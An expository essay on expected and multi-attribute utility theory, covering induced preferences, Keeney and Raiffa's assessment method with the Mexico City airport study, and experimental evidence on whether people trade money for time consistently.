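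### Too little constraint or too much?

Chetty's figures conflict with direct studies of risk. People demand high returns for holding shares and pay a lot to insure against modest losses, and explaining this with the utility curve for money often requires a far higher γ. Elminejad and colleagues' mean for finance was between 2 and 7, and the larger job gamble in Kimball and colleagues' survey gave a median of 4.72.

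A rise in wages gives people a reason to work more, because each hour pays better (the substitution effect), and a reason to work less, because they are richer (the income effect). If γ were 4.72, the income effect would have to be about 2.4 times the substitution effect for someone with 50 cents of other income per dollar of wages and the most complementarity that Chetty allows. According to Chetty, the long-run trend in working hours allows a ratio of at most about 1.3. Comparing logarithms raises this limit to about 1.7, which is still too low for a γ of 4.72.

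Choices between money and time alone leave γ open. But the theory requires one utility function to fit those choices, spending after a job loss, and gambles, and together these constrain the function so tightly that none fits everything people do. As a description of people, the theory is therefore too restrictive, not too vague. If "people maximise utility" could accommodate anything, evidence about working hours could not conflict with evidence about insurance.

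Chetty concludes that something besides the diminishing value of money must account for much of people's caution. It could be loss aversion, as with Rabin's small bets, or commitments that are hard to change. Someone with a large mortgage has to cover even a small loss by cutting food, clothes and holidays, which hurts more than if she could spread the cuts across all her spending. Unlike Rabin's argument, Chetty's limits caution over risks to wealth of any size. An agent that satisfied the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms would not have this problem, because the utility function we derived from its gambles would also predict its working hours.

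### Money as a means

Most people want money for what they can do with it, so a gamble over money is worth more to someone who can adapt to the result. Suppose Omar normally spends $800 a week and can bet on a coin toss that pays him $400 this week if he wins. If he has already committed to 40 hours of work, he would risk up to $267. If he can choose his hours after the toss, he would risk up to $320, because he could work ten fewer hours after a win and eight more after a loss. His utility function for money and free time is the same in both cases, but his willingness to gamble is different. Chetty proves more generally that the freedom to adjust working time always reduces aversion to risks over wealth.

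Omar can adjust his hours only if he learns the result in time. Ergin and Sarver (2015), in *Hidden actions and preferences for timing of resolution of uncertainty*, give the example of someone who may get a promotion and a large raise several years from now. If she learned today that she would get them, she could save less or borrow and start spending more straight away. If she has to wait to find out, spending more today could leave her in debt without the raise to pay for it. Early news is worth something to her even though the money would arrive on the same date either way.

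Economists call preferences of this kind "induced", because an agent's preferences over money follow from its preferences over what it will do with the money. Kreps and Porteus (1979), in *Temporal von Neumann-Morgenstern and induced preferences*, showed that induced preferences typically don't fit the expected utility formula, even if the underlying preferences do. We can see why by supposing that Dana may get a bonus and is thinking of taking a month of unpaid leave. Her utilities for complete outcomes, each consisting of a bonus and a plan, are as follows:

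| Plan | No bonus | $2,000 bonus | $5,000 bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep working | 40 | 60 | 70 |
| Take the leave | 0 | 50 | 120 |

With no bonus, the leave would be a disaster because she couldn't pay her rent. With $5,000, she could spend the month travelling.

Suppose first that she must commit to a plan before she learns the size of the bonus. If her employer guarantees $2,000, she keeps working and gets a utility of 60. If she faces an even chance of $5,000 or nothing, her best plan is to take the leave, which has an expected utility of ½ × 120 + ½ × 0 = 60. She is therefore indifferent between the guaranteed bonus and the gamble.

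Now suppose her employer will toss a coin to decide between these two arrangements, and she must choose her plan before she learns the result of the toss or the size of her bonus. She has a ½ chance of $2,000, a ¼ chance of $5,000 and a ¼ chance of nothing. Her expected utility is 30 + 17.5 + 10 = 57.5 if she keeps working and 25 + 30 + 0 = 55 if she takes the leave. Even with the better plan, she likes the mixture less than either arrangement. This violates independence, which requires an agent that is indifferent between two options to be just as happy with a coin toss between them. No utility function for bonuses alone can therefore represent her preferences, because it would have to give the mixture the same expected utility as each arrangement, and she ranks the mixture lower.

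Dana's preferences over complete outcomes break no axiom, because she calculated every expected utility from the same table. The guaranteed bonus and the gamble call for different plans, and when the two are mixed, she has to choose one plan for both. If she always learned her bonus before planning, she could choose the better plan for each bonus, and a utility function for bonuses would exist, with values of 40 for nothing, 60 for $2,000 and 120 for $5,000. The gamble would then have an expected utility of 80, and she would prefer it to the guaranteed $2,000. If her employer refused her any leave, the values would be 40, 60 and 70. The gamble's expected utility would be only 55, and she would prefer the guarantee.

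*Behavior under risk* (Epstein, 1992) cites *Temporal risk and the nature of induced preferences* (Machina, 1984) for the point that a delay before the result can justify departures from the expected utility formula. An economist who saw only Dana's choices between bonuses might instead put them down to irrationality or an odd taste for risk. If preferences that depart from the formula change smoothly as the probabilities change, then for small changes to any given gamble, the agent behaves almost as if it had an ordinary utility function for money, though that function may differ from one gamble to another. Kreps and Porteus proposed a broader kind of utility that depends on when the agent learns the result. It can represent a preference for early news, but not Dana's dislike of the mixture, because in that case all the news arrives at the same time.

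The delay can matter even when there is nothing to plan. Pope and Selten (2010), in *Risk in a simple temporal framework for expected utility theory*, describe someone who pays $2 for a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of $1 million. The ticket wins only $1 on average, and its main benefit may be the hope of winning, so the buyer may want the draw to be as late as possible. To cover this case, an outcome has to include the time spent hoping as well as the money.

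## How are goals that affect one another combined into one function?

We were given Omar's and Mei's utility functions, but for anyone else we have to find the function. We found Dana's by comparing each package with a gamble between the best package and the worst. This method works however much her goals affect one another, because she judges every package as a whole. Abbas (2010), in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*, applies it to salary and vacation time and observes that it is enough on its own when there are only a few packages. With many packages, it takes too many questions. Ten levels of money and ten of free time make 100 packages, and six goals with ten levels each make a million.

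Multi-attribute utility theory reduces the number of questions. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set it out in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). *Multiple Criteria Decision Making, Multiattribute Utility Theory* (Wallenius, Dyer and colleagues, 2008) puts it first among the methods for choosing from a limited list of options. An attribute is one of the things an outcome is scored on, such as cost or travel time. If an agent's preferences have certain regularities, we can draw one curve for each attribute and combine the curves using a few constants.

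### Independence

Two attributes are preferentially independent of the others if the agent's preferences among combinations of the two stay the same whatever the fixed levels of the others. This condition can easily fail. Suppose jobs differ in pay, length of commute and days a week in the office. Someone who has to go in five days a week might give up a lot of pay for a shorter commute, but she would give up none if she could work entirely from home. Her trade-off between pay and commute therefore depends on the number of days she has to be in the office.

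An attribute is utility independent if the agent's preferences among gambles on that attribute alone stay the same whatever the fixed levels of the other attributes. Abbas describes a function that violates this condition, the logarithm of the total of this year's and next year's income. Suppose there is no interest, and an agent with this function can either take $10,000 this year or toss a coin for $20,000 or $5,000. If the agent will earn nothing next year, it is indifferent between the two, like Bernoulli's agent. If it will earn $90,000 next year, the toss is worth about $12,225 to it, so it takes the toss.

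The word "independence" is misleading here, because goals can satisfy both conditions and still affect one another. Mei's function, c × L, makes a free hour more valuable the more money she has. But her utility for money is a straight line at every level of free time, so free time doesn't affect her attitude to gambles on money. Utility independence allows one attribute to change how much another matters, as long as it doesn't change the shape of the other's utility curve.

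### The formula for two attributes

If each of two attributes is utility independent of the other, the utility function must have this form, as Keeney (1975) explains in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*:

U = k₁·U₁ + k₂·U₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)·U₁·U₂

If the attributes are money and free time, U₁ is the agent's curve for money and U₂ is its curve for free time. Both run from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best. U runs from 0, when both attributes are at their worst, to 1, when both are at their best. The constant k₁ is the utility of the best level of money with the worst level of free time, and k₂ is the utility of the reverse.

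Since the agent's attitude to gambles on money is the same at every level of free time, a change in free time can only shift or stretch its utility curve for money. This means that U = a + b·U₁, where a and b depend only on free time. When money is at its worst level, U₁ = 0, so a = k₂·U₂. When money is at its best level, U₁ = 1, so U = a + b. This sum rises with U₂ from k₁ at the worst level of free time to 1 at the best, so a + b = k₁ + (1 − k₁)·U₂. Subtracting a gives b = k₁ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)·U₂, and substituting a and b into the first equation gives the formula.

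The quantity b is the utility the agent gains when its money goes from the worst level to the best. If k₁ and k₂ add up to less than 1, b grows as free time increases, so money and free time are complements. If they add up to more than 1, b shrinks as free time increases, so money and free time partly substitute for each other. If they add up to exactly 1, the last term disappears and the function is additive, like Omar's.

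For three or more attributes, it is enough that one attribute is utility independent of all the rest and that each pair containing it is preferentially independent of the others. The function is then either additive, a plain weighted sum, or multiplicative:

1 + k·U = (1 + k·k₁·U₁)(1 + k·k₂·U₂) … (1 + k·kₙ·Uₙ)

The extra constant k can be calculated from the other constants without asking the person any more questions. When every attribute is at its best, the equation becomes 1 + k = (1 + k·k₁) … (1 + k·kₙ), which can be solved for k. Keeney published the proof in *Multiplicative Utility Functions* (1974) and noted that there are only as many conditions to check as there are attributes. Each condition involves either a trade-off between two attributes or gambles on one. With six attributes, this means assessing six curves and six constants instead of the million separate packages.

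### Finding the curves and constants

Suppose Ines, a laboratory technician, is comparing one-year contracts, and an analyst wants to find her utility function. They start by choosing the attributes and their ranges. The contracts differ in bonus, from $0 to $10,000, and in extra leave, from 0 to 20 days.

Next, the analyst tests for independence. With no extra leave, Ines finds a bonus of $4,000 as good as a coin toss between $10,000 and nothing. The analyst asks again with 10 days of leave, and then with 20. If her answer is $4,000 each time, and her answers about other gambles on the bonus also stay the same, her utility for money is independent of leave. If her answer changes to $6,000, the formula doesn't apply. The analyst tests leave in the same way, with the bonus fixed.

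The same answers give the curves. Since $4,000 is as good as an even chance of the best bonus or the worst, its U₁ is 0.5. Further questions about coin tosses give a U₁ of 0.25 for $1,800 and 0.75 for $6,700, and a smooth curve through these points gives about 0.6 for $5,000. Suppose 8 days of leave have a U₂ of 0.5.

To find k₁, the analyst offers Ines the full bonus with no extra leave, or a gamble that gives her the full bonus and all 20 days with probability p and neither otherwise. She is indifferent at p = 0.5, so k₁ = 0.5. When the certain option is 20 days with no bonus, she is indifferent at p = 0.3, so k₂ = 0.3. That leaves 0.2 for the last term:

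U = 0.5·U₁ + 0.3·U₂ + 0.2·U₁·U₂

| | No extra leave | 20 days of leave |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0 | 0.3 |
| $10,000 bonus | 0.5 | 1 |

The full bonus adds 0.5 to her utility if she has no extra leave, and 0.7 if she has 20 days of it to spend the money in. The function also covers contracts she has never considered. One with $4,000 and 8 days scores 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.45, so she should prefer the full bonus with no leave, which scores 0.5.

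Finally, the analyst checks the function by asking Ines a new question: how large a bonus, with no extra leave, would be exactly as good as 20 days of extra leave with no bonus? Under the function, 0.5·U₁ must equal 0.3, so U₁ is 0.6 and the answer should be about $5,000. If Ines says $7,000, her answers are inconsistent, and she and the analyst have to review them.

We can also measure directly how far Ines's two goals affect each other by offering her a choice between two coin tosses. The first gives her both the full bonus and the full leave on heads, and neither on tails. The second gives her only the bonus on heads and only the leave on tails. Each toss gives her an even chance of the bonus and of the leave, so she would be indifferent between them if her function were additive. But the first has an expected utility of ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5, and the second has ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.4.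 She therefore prefers the first, and would do so until the chance of getting both fell to 40%. The difference in expected utility between the two tosses is always half the coefficient of the last term in her function. That coefficient measures how far her goals affect each other, so we can include the effect when we state her payoffs, which the complaint says nobody can do.

People find some of these questions hard. Keeney and Sicherman (1975), in *An Interactive Computer Program for Assessing and Analyzing Preferences Concerning Multiple Objectives*, warn that the gambles used to find the constants change every attribute at once, from one extreme to the other. Analysts therefore often ask such a question only about the attribute with the largest constant, and find the other constants from trade-offs between two attributes, like the one between leave and a $5,000 bonus. Keeney and Sicherman's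 program also accepted comparisons between less extreme packages and solved the resulting equations. It then displayed other packages that the user ought to find equally good, so that the user could correct any that looked wrong.

Keeney describes two early trials. In a study published in 1965, Yntema and Klem asked twenty US Air Force pilots about the safety of landing with different cloud ceilings, visibility and remaining fuel. They built a utility function for each pilot, compared its predictions with the pilot's choices between 40 pairs of situations, and judged the results satisfactory. In the other trial, Keeney questioned the nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and had to weigh the risk of running short against the risk of blood going out of date. She had no scientific training, but the questioning went smoothly. Keeney came to suspect that willingness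 to think hard about the consequences matters more than mathematical education.

### The Mexico City airport

In 1971, Mexico's Ministry of Public Works had to recommend how to develop the capital's airports for the rest of the century. Keeney and Raiffa (1993), in *Airport Development for Mexico City*, recall that they and Richard de Neufville of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology advised the ministry that summer, and that the three consultants spent 50 working days on it in all. The study scored each plan on six attributes, which Keeney (1973) had earlier described in *A Decision Analysis with Multiple Objectives*:

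- total cost, in millions of pesos
- capacity, in take-offs and landings per hour
- travel time to and from the airport, in minutes
- the number of people killed or seriously injured in each accident
- the number of people whom construction would displace
- the number of people exposed to loud aircraft noise.

The team assessed the preferences of one official, the country's Director of Airports. Capacity mattered in 1975, 1985 and 1995, so it had its own small utility function, whose result went into the main one. The complete function therefore needed eight curves and nine constants. After checking the independence conditions, the team adopted the multiplicative form. They found the constants with gambles over all the attributes at once, like the ones the analyst offered Ines, and checked them against trade-offs between two attributes at a time. They also estimated the probabilities of each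 plan's possible effects, calculated expected utilities, and varied the constants and probabilities to see how the results changed.

The ministry wanted to close the existing airport, which the city had surrounded, and build a new one at Zumpango, 40 kilometres to the north. According to Borins, Raiffa recommended upgrading the existing airport before making such a large and irrevocable commitment. The government expropriated land at Zumpango in 1974, but local opposition prevented the development, and the government revoked the expropriation in 2001. The old airport grew to handle nearly 40 million passengers a year. When it reached its limit, the government started building a $13 billion replacement at a closer site, Texcoco, but a later political decision stopped the work partway through.

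The outcome is weak evidence for the utility function, although Borins credits Raiffa with foresight because airports elsewhere also turned out to have more room to grow than planners expected. The advice to proceed in stages also drew on a second model of political effects, prestige and the flexibility to change course. Keeney says that this work had a major effect on the ministry's recommendations to the president, but that its effect on the final decision is unclear. The function also represented only the Director's preferences. The people whom a new airport would have displaced might have chosen very different constants, and the method doesn't determine whose constants to use.

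### What the constants depend on

The sizes of k₁ and k₂ depend on the ranges of money and leave on offer, so k₁ = 0.5 and k₂ = 0.3 do not show that money matters more to Ines than time. If the largest bonus on offer were only $4,000, the best contract would be $4,000 with 20 days, which has a utility of 0.25 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.65 on the old scale. To make this 1 on the new scale, we divide every utility by 0.65. The $4,000 alone then scores 0.25 / 0.65, or about 0.38, and the leave alone scores 0.3 / 0.65, or about 0.46. Leave now has the larger constant, although Ines still ranks every contract as she did before.

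Whether money or time matters more to her therefore depends on the amounts being compared. A questionnaire that asks people to rate the importance of each out of ten, without stating ranges, is as vague as the complaint claims. The gamble questions avoid this problem because they name particular amounts. They may still distort the answers in other ways, and Wallenius and colleagues cite several studies of bias in how analysts obtain weights.

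A function can also count the same thing twice. Abbas gives the example of a house buyer who cares about the total cost of a house. Maintenance is part of that cost, so scoring it separately would penalise a house twice for a boiler that is expensive to maintain. Maintenance deserves its own score only if the buyer cares about it for its own sake, perhaps because she enjoys telling her friends how little her house costs to run. Similarly, if Ines dislikes commuting only because it uses up her free time, the analyst should subtract the commute from her free time and not score it separately. Telling means from ends can take careful questioning, but it can be done, for example by asking Ines whether she would still prefer the shorter commute if her free time were the same.

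When independence fails, an analyst can sometimes solve the problem by choosing better attributes. The agent with two years of income, for example, needs to score only its total income. The analyst can also group attributes, as the airport study did with capacity. Pay, commute and office days might fit the theory if commute and office days are first combined into their own function, though this adds one more constant. Keeney and Sicherman add that a simple form may be a good enough approximation, since the ranking of the options often depends more on the constants than on small changes in the curves.

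If none of this works, the number of questions the analyst has to ask rises quickly. The pilots' function, which allowed for more kinds of interaction than the multiplicative form, needed eight constants for only three attributes. If the shape of the curve for money changes with free time, the analyst has to draw a new curve for each level of free time, and in the worst case has to ask about every package separately. The utility function is harder to find when independence fails, but it is still defined, because the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms don't require a convenient formula.

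### Do all motives fit on one scale?

The procedure assumes that Ines can compare a bonus with leave. Edmonds, in *The Possible Incommensurability of Utilities and the Learning of Goals*, argues that some motives may be too different to compare. Someone might want both income and love, with no meaningful way to convert one into the other. When no action is best for both, the person may not be maximising anything.

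People do choose between income and love, but Edmonds argues that it is circular to infer an exchange rate from a choice and then use that rate to explain the same choice. The rate would be useful only if it also predicted what the person does in other situations. People also put prices on all sorts of things, but Edmonds suggests this may be because money is the only practical medium for some exchanges. A marriage can have large financial consequences without either partner having decided on it by maximising a single quantity.

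Edmonds's main example is chess. Early in a game, players can't calculate which moves will lead to a win, so they judge positions by rough indicators such as their number of pieces, the central squares they control and the time left on the clock. The exchange rate between these indicators, such as how many squares a piece is worth, varies with the position and the opponent. Edmonds concludes that this rate emerges from the process of deciding and that players don't start with one.

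But pieces and squares are means to winning, and expected utility theory predicts that the rate at which a player trades one for the other will vary, even though the utilities of winning and losing stay the same. A player who cares only about winning should give up a piece for control of the centre when this improves the chance of a win, and refuse when it doesn't. Edmonds also says that the trade-off might vary between matches with the same position and opponent. This is harder to explain, unless something else that matters to the player has changed, such as how tired he is.

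Income and love are a better case for Edmonds, because someone may want both for their own sake. But the charge of circularity doesn't apply to the procedure we used for Ines, because the analyst found her function from one set of answers and used it to predict another. Yntema and Klem tested their pilots in the same way. Success with landing conditions or blood supplies doesn't guarantee that the procedure will work for love, and if the predictions fail however carefully the analyst asks, Edmonds is right about that person. Edmonds accepts that only evidence can settle whether people act as if they maximise a single utility, and considers the evidence equivocal at best.

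The theory's supporters agree that pesos, minutes and lives have no natural common unit. Bell, Keeney and Raiffa (1977), in *Conflicting Objectives in Decisions*, write that there is "no magic formula" for trading them off. The person deciding has to supply the exchange rates, and the theory ensures that those rates are consistent with one another.

Other methods try to do without a single score. Bernard Roy and others developed "outranking" methods, such as ELECTRE and PROMETHEE, which some scholars call the French school. In a typical version, one plan outranks another if it does at least as well on enough of the important criteria and isn't disastrously worse on any of them. If neither plan outranks the other, they are left unranked. Interactive methods work without an explicit utility function. The decision maker looks at a possible solution, says which criteria he would relax to improve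 the others, and repeats this with each new solution until he is satisfied.

*Building Consensus in Environmental Impact Assessment Through Multicriteria Modeling and Sensitivity Analysis* also uses Mexico City's new airport as a test case, ranking two sites with a combination of two of these rival methods. The analytic hierarchy process works out weights from people's judgements of which of two criteria is more important. Compromise programming looks for the option closest to an ideal that does best on every criterion. Both methods still combine the criteria into an overall score. The study also calculates how likely the ranking is to change if the weights are wrong.

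Methods that avoid an overall score still require judgements about trade-offs. In an outranking method, someone must decide which criteria are important, how many of them are enough and what counts as disastrous. In an interactive method, the decision maker judges trade-offs one at a time, and Wallenius and colleagues describe the answers as implicit information about the decision maker's preferences. These methods may still be easier to use than an overall score, especially when there are many options and their results are fairly certain.

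Abbas has a more fundamental objection to the rivals. When results are uncertain, anyone who ranks options by something other than expected utility must break at least one of the axioms, and Abbas asks which one they would give up. This is a serious challenge to a method that breaks an axiom unintentionally. Supporters of outranking can answer that they deliberately give up completeness, because they think some pairs of options should stay unranked.

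## Do people have a consistent exchange rate between money and time?

The analyst who found Ines's utility function checked it by asking her a question in a new form. If her new answer had conflicted with her earlier ones, no utility function would have fitted them all. Researchers have run similar checks on how real people trade money for time. Some results are orderly, but many people's answers conflict.

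### What a minute is worth to a Lyft passenger

The largest body of orderly evidence comes from the ride-hailing company Lyft. *The Value of Time in the United States* (Goldszmidt, List and colleagues, 2020) analyses two experiments in which Lyft randomly varied the prices and waiting times customers saw in its app. Some customers had to wait at least 60, 150 or 240 seconds longer than usual. The experiments covered 13 cities, 3.7 million customers and 14.8 million occasions when someone opened the app and saw a price and a waiting time.

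When the price of a Lyft ride rose by 1%, requests fell by about 0.59%. When the wait rose by 1%, they fell by about 0.043%. A 1% longer wait therefore reduced requests as much as a price rise of about 0.073% (0.043/0.59). The average wait was 3.08 minutes and the average price was $13.83, according to the University of Chicago's *For Lyft users, time is money*. So 1.85 extra seconds mattered about as much as one extra cent, which values time at a little under $20 an hour. Goldszmidt and colleagues' own estimate is $19.38, which was close to the median American wage after tax.

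The rate varied with the circumstances. Time was worth 50% more during rush hour than at other times, 20% more in city centres than in suburbs, and 10% more on weekdays than at weekends. Rain raised its value by about 15% and snow by about 20%. Each extra minute also mattered more when the wait was already long.

This variation is consistent with having stable preferences. People would be inconsistent only if they valued the same hour, in the same circumstances, at two different rates. To someone with a meeting at nine, saving ten minutes on a wet Monday morning and saving ten minutes on a Sunday afternoon are different outcomes. In the earlier example, an hour's value to Omar doubled from $20 to $40 when his free time was halved, though his utility function stayed the same. Passengers were also less willing to wait when they had other transport nearby, but they may have valued their time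 no more than anyone else and had a better alternative to waiting.

We can't tell from the Lyft data whether individuals have a consistent rate. The $19.38 is an average over millions of people, and an average can be stable even if many individuals' rates are not. Lyft's customers also made only one kind of trade, money for a shorter wait. To find out whether someone's rate is consistent, we need to measure it in two different ways and see whether the results agree.

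### Money, work and a lottery ticket

Agness, Baseler and colleagues (2024), in *Valuing the Time of the Self-Employed*, did this by adding a third thing to trade. In April and May 2019, they visited 332 farming households in western Kenya. The third thing was a lottery ticket with a one-in-ten chance of winning an irrigation pump. One adult from each household answered three questions:

- What is the least you would accept, in cash, for two hours of weeding or preparing land?
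- What is the most you would pay, in cash, for a ticket?
- What is the most time you would work, at the same kind of job, for a ticket?

The trades were real, and the farmers had good reason to answer truthfully. Before each visit, the researchers sealed a randomly chosen wage and ticket price in an envelope. A farmer who said they would pay up to 100 shillings bought the ticket at the price in the envelope if that price was 100 or less. Understating their limit could not lower the price, but it could stop them from buying a ticket at a price they were willing to pay.

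The question about wages directly measures the value of an hour of a farmer's time, and the two questions about tickets measure it indirectly. Someone who would give up at most 100 shillings or 4 hours for a ticket apparently values an hour at 25 shillings. If one utility function covers money, time and tickets, the direct and indirect values should be about the same. On average, the direct value was 83 shillings, almost exactly the local wage for casual work, and the indirect value was 30 shillings. The direct value was higher for 81% of the farmers.

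One farmer, from the village of Turumba A, wanted 80 shillings an hour and would give at most 100 shillings or 4 hours for a ticket. These answers run in a circle:

- The farmer prefers 3 free hours to 150 shillings, because 3 hours of work would have to pay at least 240.
- The farmer prefers 150 shillings to the ticket, because 100 is the most the ticket is worth in cash.
- The farmer prefers the ticket to 3 free hours, because it is worth up to 4 hours of work.

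No utility function can fit all three preferences, and in principle a trader could exploit them with a money pump.

Some obvious explanations for the gap between the direct and indirect values of an hour don't work. A farmer who is short of cash will pay less for a ticket but will also accept a lower wage, so both values should fall together. Dislike of risk should reduce the cash bid and the time bid for a ticket in the same proportion. If work becomes more tiring with every hour, working four hours for a ticket should be more tiring per hour than a two-hour job, which would make the indirect value higher than the direct one. Most farmers' answers implied the opposite.

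Random mistakes can't easily explain the result either. Economists have often found circular choices, but Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) recognise in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* that these don't always reveal a problem with the theory. Someone with consistent preferences will sometimes make a mistake. If mistakes were as likely to raise an answer as to lower it, the direct value should have been lower for about half of the farmers, but it was lower for only 17%.

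### Does cash distort the answers?

Agness and colleagues suppose that each farmer has a true value for an hour, and that something distorts the farmers' answers, some more than others. To find out which answers are distorted, they compared farmers whose answers implied two very different values with farmers whose two values were close. Those with large gaps asked for higher wages and offered less cash for the ticket, but they did not offer more hours. The distortion therefore seems to arise when a trade involves cash, and not when farmers trade work for goods.

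Some of this pattern comes from how we calculate the gap. We use the farmer's own answers, so anyone who happens to name a high wage will tend to have a large gap. The same is true of anyone who happens to offer many hours, but the time bids had no relation to the gap.

We can correct the answers using the model's estimates, in which 39% of the gap, measured in logarithms, comes from the wage question and 61% from the cash bid. The farmer in Turumba A gave a direct value of 80 shillings and an indirect value of 25, a ratio of 3.2. The corrected value of an hour is therefore 80 / 3.2^0.39, or about 51 shillings. The average corrected value across the whole sample is 49 shillings, which is 60% of the market wage.

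Farmers whose two values nearly agreed should need hardly any correction, so they provide a check on this figure. Their direct value averaged 54 shillings, close to the corrected average of 49 for everyone else. The gap between the two values was also smaller among farmers who had recently done or hired casual work, and among those who were used to buying things with cash. Perhaps people with less experience of cash are more afraid of being cheated when it is involved, or mind losing it more.

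The correction would miss an exaggeration shared by every farmer. If they had all offered, say, twice as many hours as a ticket was really worth, the time bids would still be unrelated to the gap. Farmers may find it easy to promise work. A quarter of those who owed work for a ticket did not complete it on the agreed day, while 12% of those who owed cash failed to pay on time. Agness and colleagues repeated the analysis with the farmers most likely to keep their word and found little difference. But a similar pattern has appeared outside Kenya. *Non-monetary numeraires*, a study of health programmes in Uganda, cites a Korean survey in which people were willing to do far more work for cleaner river water than their cash offers implied, so they offered either too much work or too little cash.

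*Money, Time, and the Stability of Consumer Preferences* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2015) also links inconsistent choices to money. In three experiments, people made more circular choices among products after thinking about money, but not after thinking about time. In two further experiments, people chose more consistently when the researchers tried to reduce the mental noise that comes with calculating about money. Lee and colleagues suggest that people judge money analytically and time more by feeling.

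### Fixing the time or fixing the pay

A person's answers to two questions about the same trade of money for time might also conflict. A researcher could tell her the length of a job and ask how much pay she wants for it, or tell her the pay and ask how long she would work.

Someone with a single utility function should give matching answers to the two questions. If $50 is the least she would accept for three hours of work, then three hours is the most she would work for $50. Suppose instead that a worker wants at least $20 for two hours, or $10 an hour, but says she would work at most two hours for $70, or $35 an hour. If we offer her $70 for two and a quarter hours, her second answer implies that she should refuse. But at her first rate she would want only $22.50 for that much work, so she should accept.

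Tedium could not explain this conflict. If the fourth hour of a dull job is worse than the first, a longer job should pay more per hour. But both of her answers concern a two-hour job, which is equally dull whether she is asked to name the payment or the hours. The conflict might instead arise because she has a familiar hourly wage to apply when she prices her time, but no such rule for turning a payment into hours.

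### Sooner or later

People also treat delays in money differently from delays in leisure. In *Estimating Time Preferences for Leisure*, Bigoni, Dragone and colleagues (2021) asked students in Montpellier to come to a laboratory three times, three weeks apart. At the first session, the students divided 30 minutes of free time between the second and third sessions, then did the same with €6. Free time meant permission to leave early instead of waiting in a cubicle without a phone. In some decisions, an equal split reduced the total, so students with even a mild preference for one date had a reason to act on it.

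| Share of decisions | More at the earlier session | Even split | More at the later session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money, even split costs nothing | 43% | 35% | 22% |
| Free time, even split costs nothing | 14% | 54% | 32% |
| Money, even split reduces the total | 55% | 32% | 13% |
| Free time, even split reduces the total | 24% | 27% | 49% |

People who preferred one date to another mostly wanted money sooner and free time later. This is a problem for economic models that apply one discount rate to every kind of benefit, but not for utility functions in general. A utility function can treat the two delays differently if its outcomes specify when the money and free time arrive.

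It is also unclear how much people's choices between payments on different dates reveal about their impatience. Someone who receives €6 in November can spend it in December, but can't save half an hour of November to use in December. In *Arbitrage Or Narrow Bracketing?*, Andreoni, Gravert and colleagues (2018) point out that if people compare an experiment's payments with what they could earn or borrow elsewhere, their choices reveal only the interest rates available to them.

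Changes of mind are harder to accommodate. For *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) paid people online to type strings of characters over three days. Participants chose how much work to do at various wages, both for the same day and for later days, and received all their pay on the third day. They chose about 14% more work for later days than for the same day. Delaying the pay had no clear effect. The experiment in *Working Over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2013) also found that people put off effort much more than they favoured immediate cash.

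Cerrone and colleagues estimate that people give future effort only 70% to 79% of the weight they give to immediate effort. At 75%, someone who would agree today to type for an hour tomorrow for £3 would want £4 once the hour was about to begin. If the pay is £3.50, on Monday she prefers to work on Tuesday, but on Tuesday she prefers not to. Her ranking of the same two outcomes has reversed, although the work, pay and dates have not changed. A utility function may fit her preferences on either day, but no single function fits both. People partly foresaw these reversals, predicting about three-quarters of the difference between the work they would schedule for later and the work they would do at once.

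### Hidden preferences or constructed ones?

Researchers have disagreed since 1971 about why people give conflicting answers about what they prefer. That year, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that many people chose a bet with a high chance of a moderate prize over a bet with a low chance of a large one, but put a higher price on the bet they had turned down. This pattern became known as preference reversal. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) describes two interpretations. Some economists think people have stable preferences, and at least one of the questions measures them badly. Many psychologists think people have no stable preferences to measure, and construct an answer when asked.

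Decision field theory, a psychological model, is one possible account of how people construct preferences. *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* explains that, in this model, a person's attention moves from one possible consequence to another. Each consequence adds weight to one of the options, and the person chooses the first option whose weight reaches a threshold. A question that draws attention to different consequences could therefore produce a different choice. For example, a Kenyan farmer may think of the going wage when offered cash for work, but of a quiet afternoon when offered a lottery ticket for the same work.

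O'Donoghue and colleagues warn that some apparent reversals may be due to random error. Suppose everyone slightly prefers the safer bet, but people make mistakes 10% of the time when choosing and 40% of the time when naming prices. Then 90% will choose the safer bet but only 60% will price it higher, even though nobody's preferences have changed. They examined 323 earlier experiments on risk and found that about 80% were compatible with stable preferences and errors of this sort.

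That is a weak test, because stable preferences are compatible with a wide range of results when we know only the overall percentages. O'Donoghue and colleagues also had data from 424 experiments in which the same people both made choices and named values. They sorted these experiments into 84 groups, and a more demanding test rejected stable preferences in about 80% of the groups. The test assumes that people's tastes and errors follow bell curves, so the rejections could mean that this assumption is wrong. But the direction of the conflict depended on the gamble. People tended to be more cautious in their choices than in their valuations when the alternative to a sure sum was a gamble with two possible results, and less cautious when the gamble had three.

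The two interpretations make different predictions. If people have a true exchange rate that certain questions distort, a correction learned from some questions should work for others. If people construct their rates, each new kind of question may need its own correction. The Kenyan results support a true rate, because the corrected value was close to the direct value given by farmers who needed little correction. The experiments on risk support construction, because a correction for gambles with two outcomes would give worse results for gambles with three.

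The smaller gap among experienced farmers fits both views, because practice with cash could help people report a rate they already had or lead them to form one. People probably have fairly definite rates for trades they make often, and improvise when a trade is unfamiliar. If so, Gelman's claim that preferences don't exist until someone asks about them is true only of unfamiliar trades.

### Utility as a description and as a norm

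Utility theory can still describe people who have true rates, but it needs a second theory of how questions distort their answers. If people construct their rates instead, no single utility function describes them, and an estimate is reliable only for the kind of choice it came from. The Lyft figure would still predict how many passengers will accept a longer wait, but it might not predict how many would take an evening job at $20 an hour. In the discussion below *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, one reader defends simple utility functions because they make good predictions, such as that people buy less of something when its price rises. The author agrees that the model is useful in some situations.

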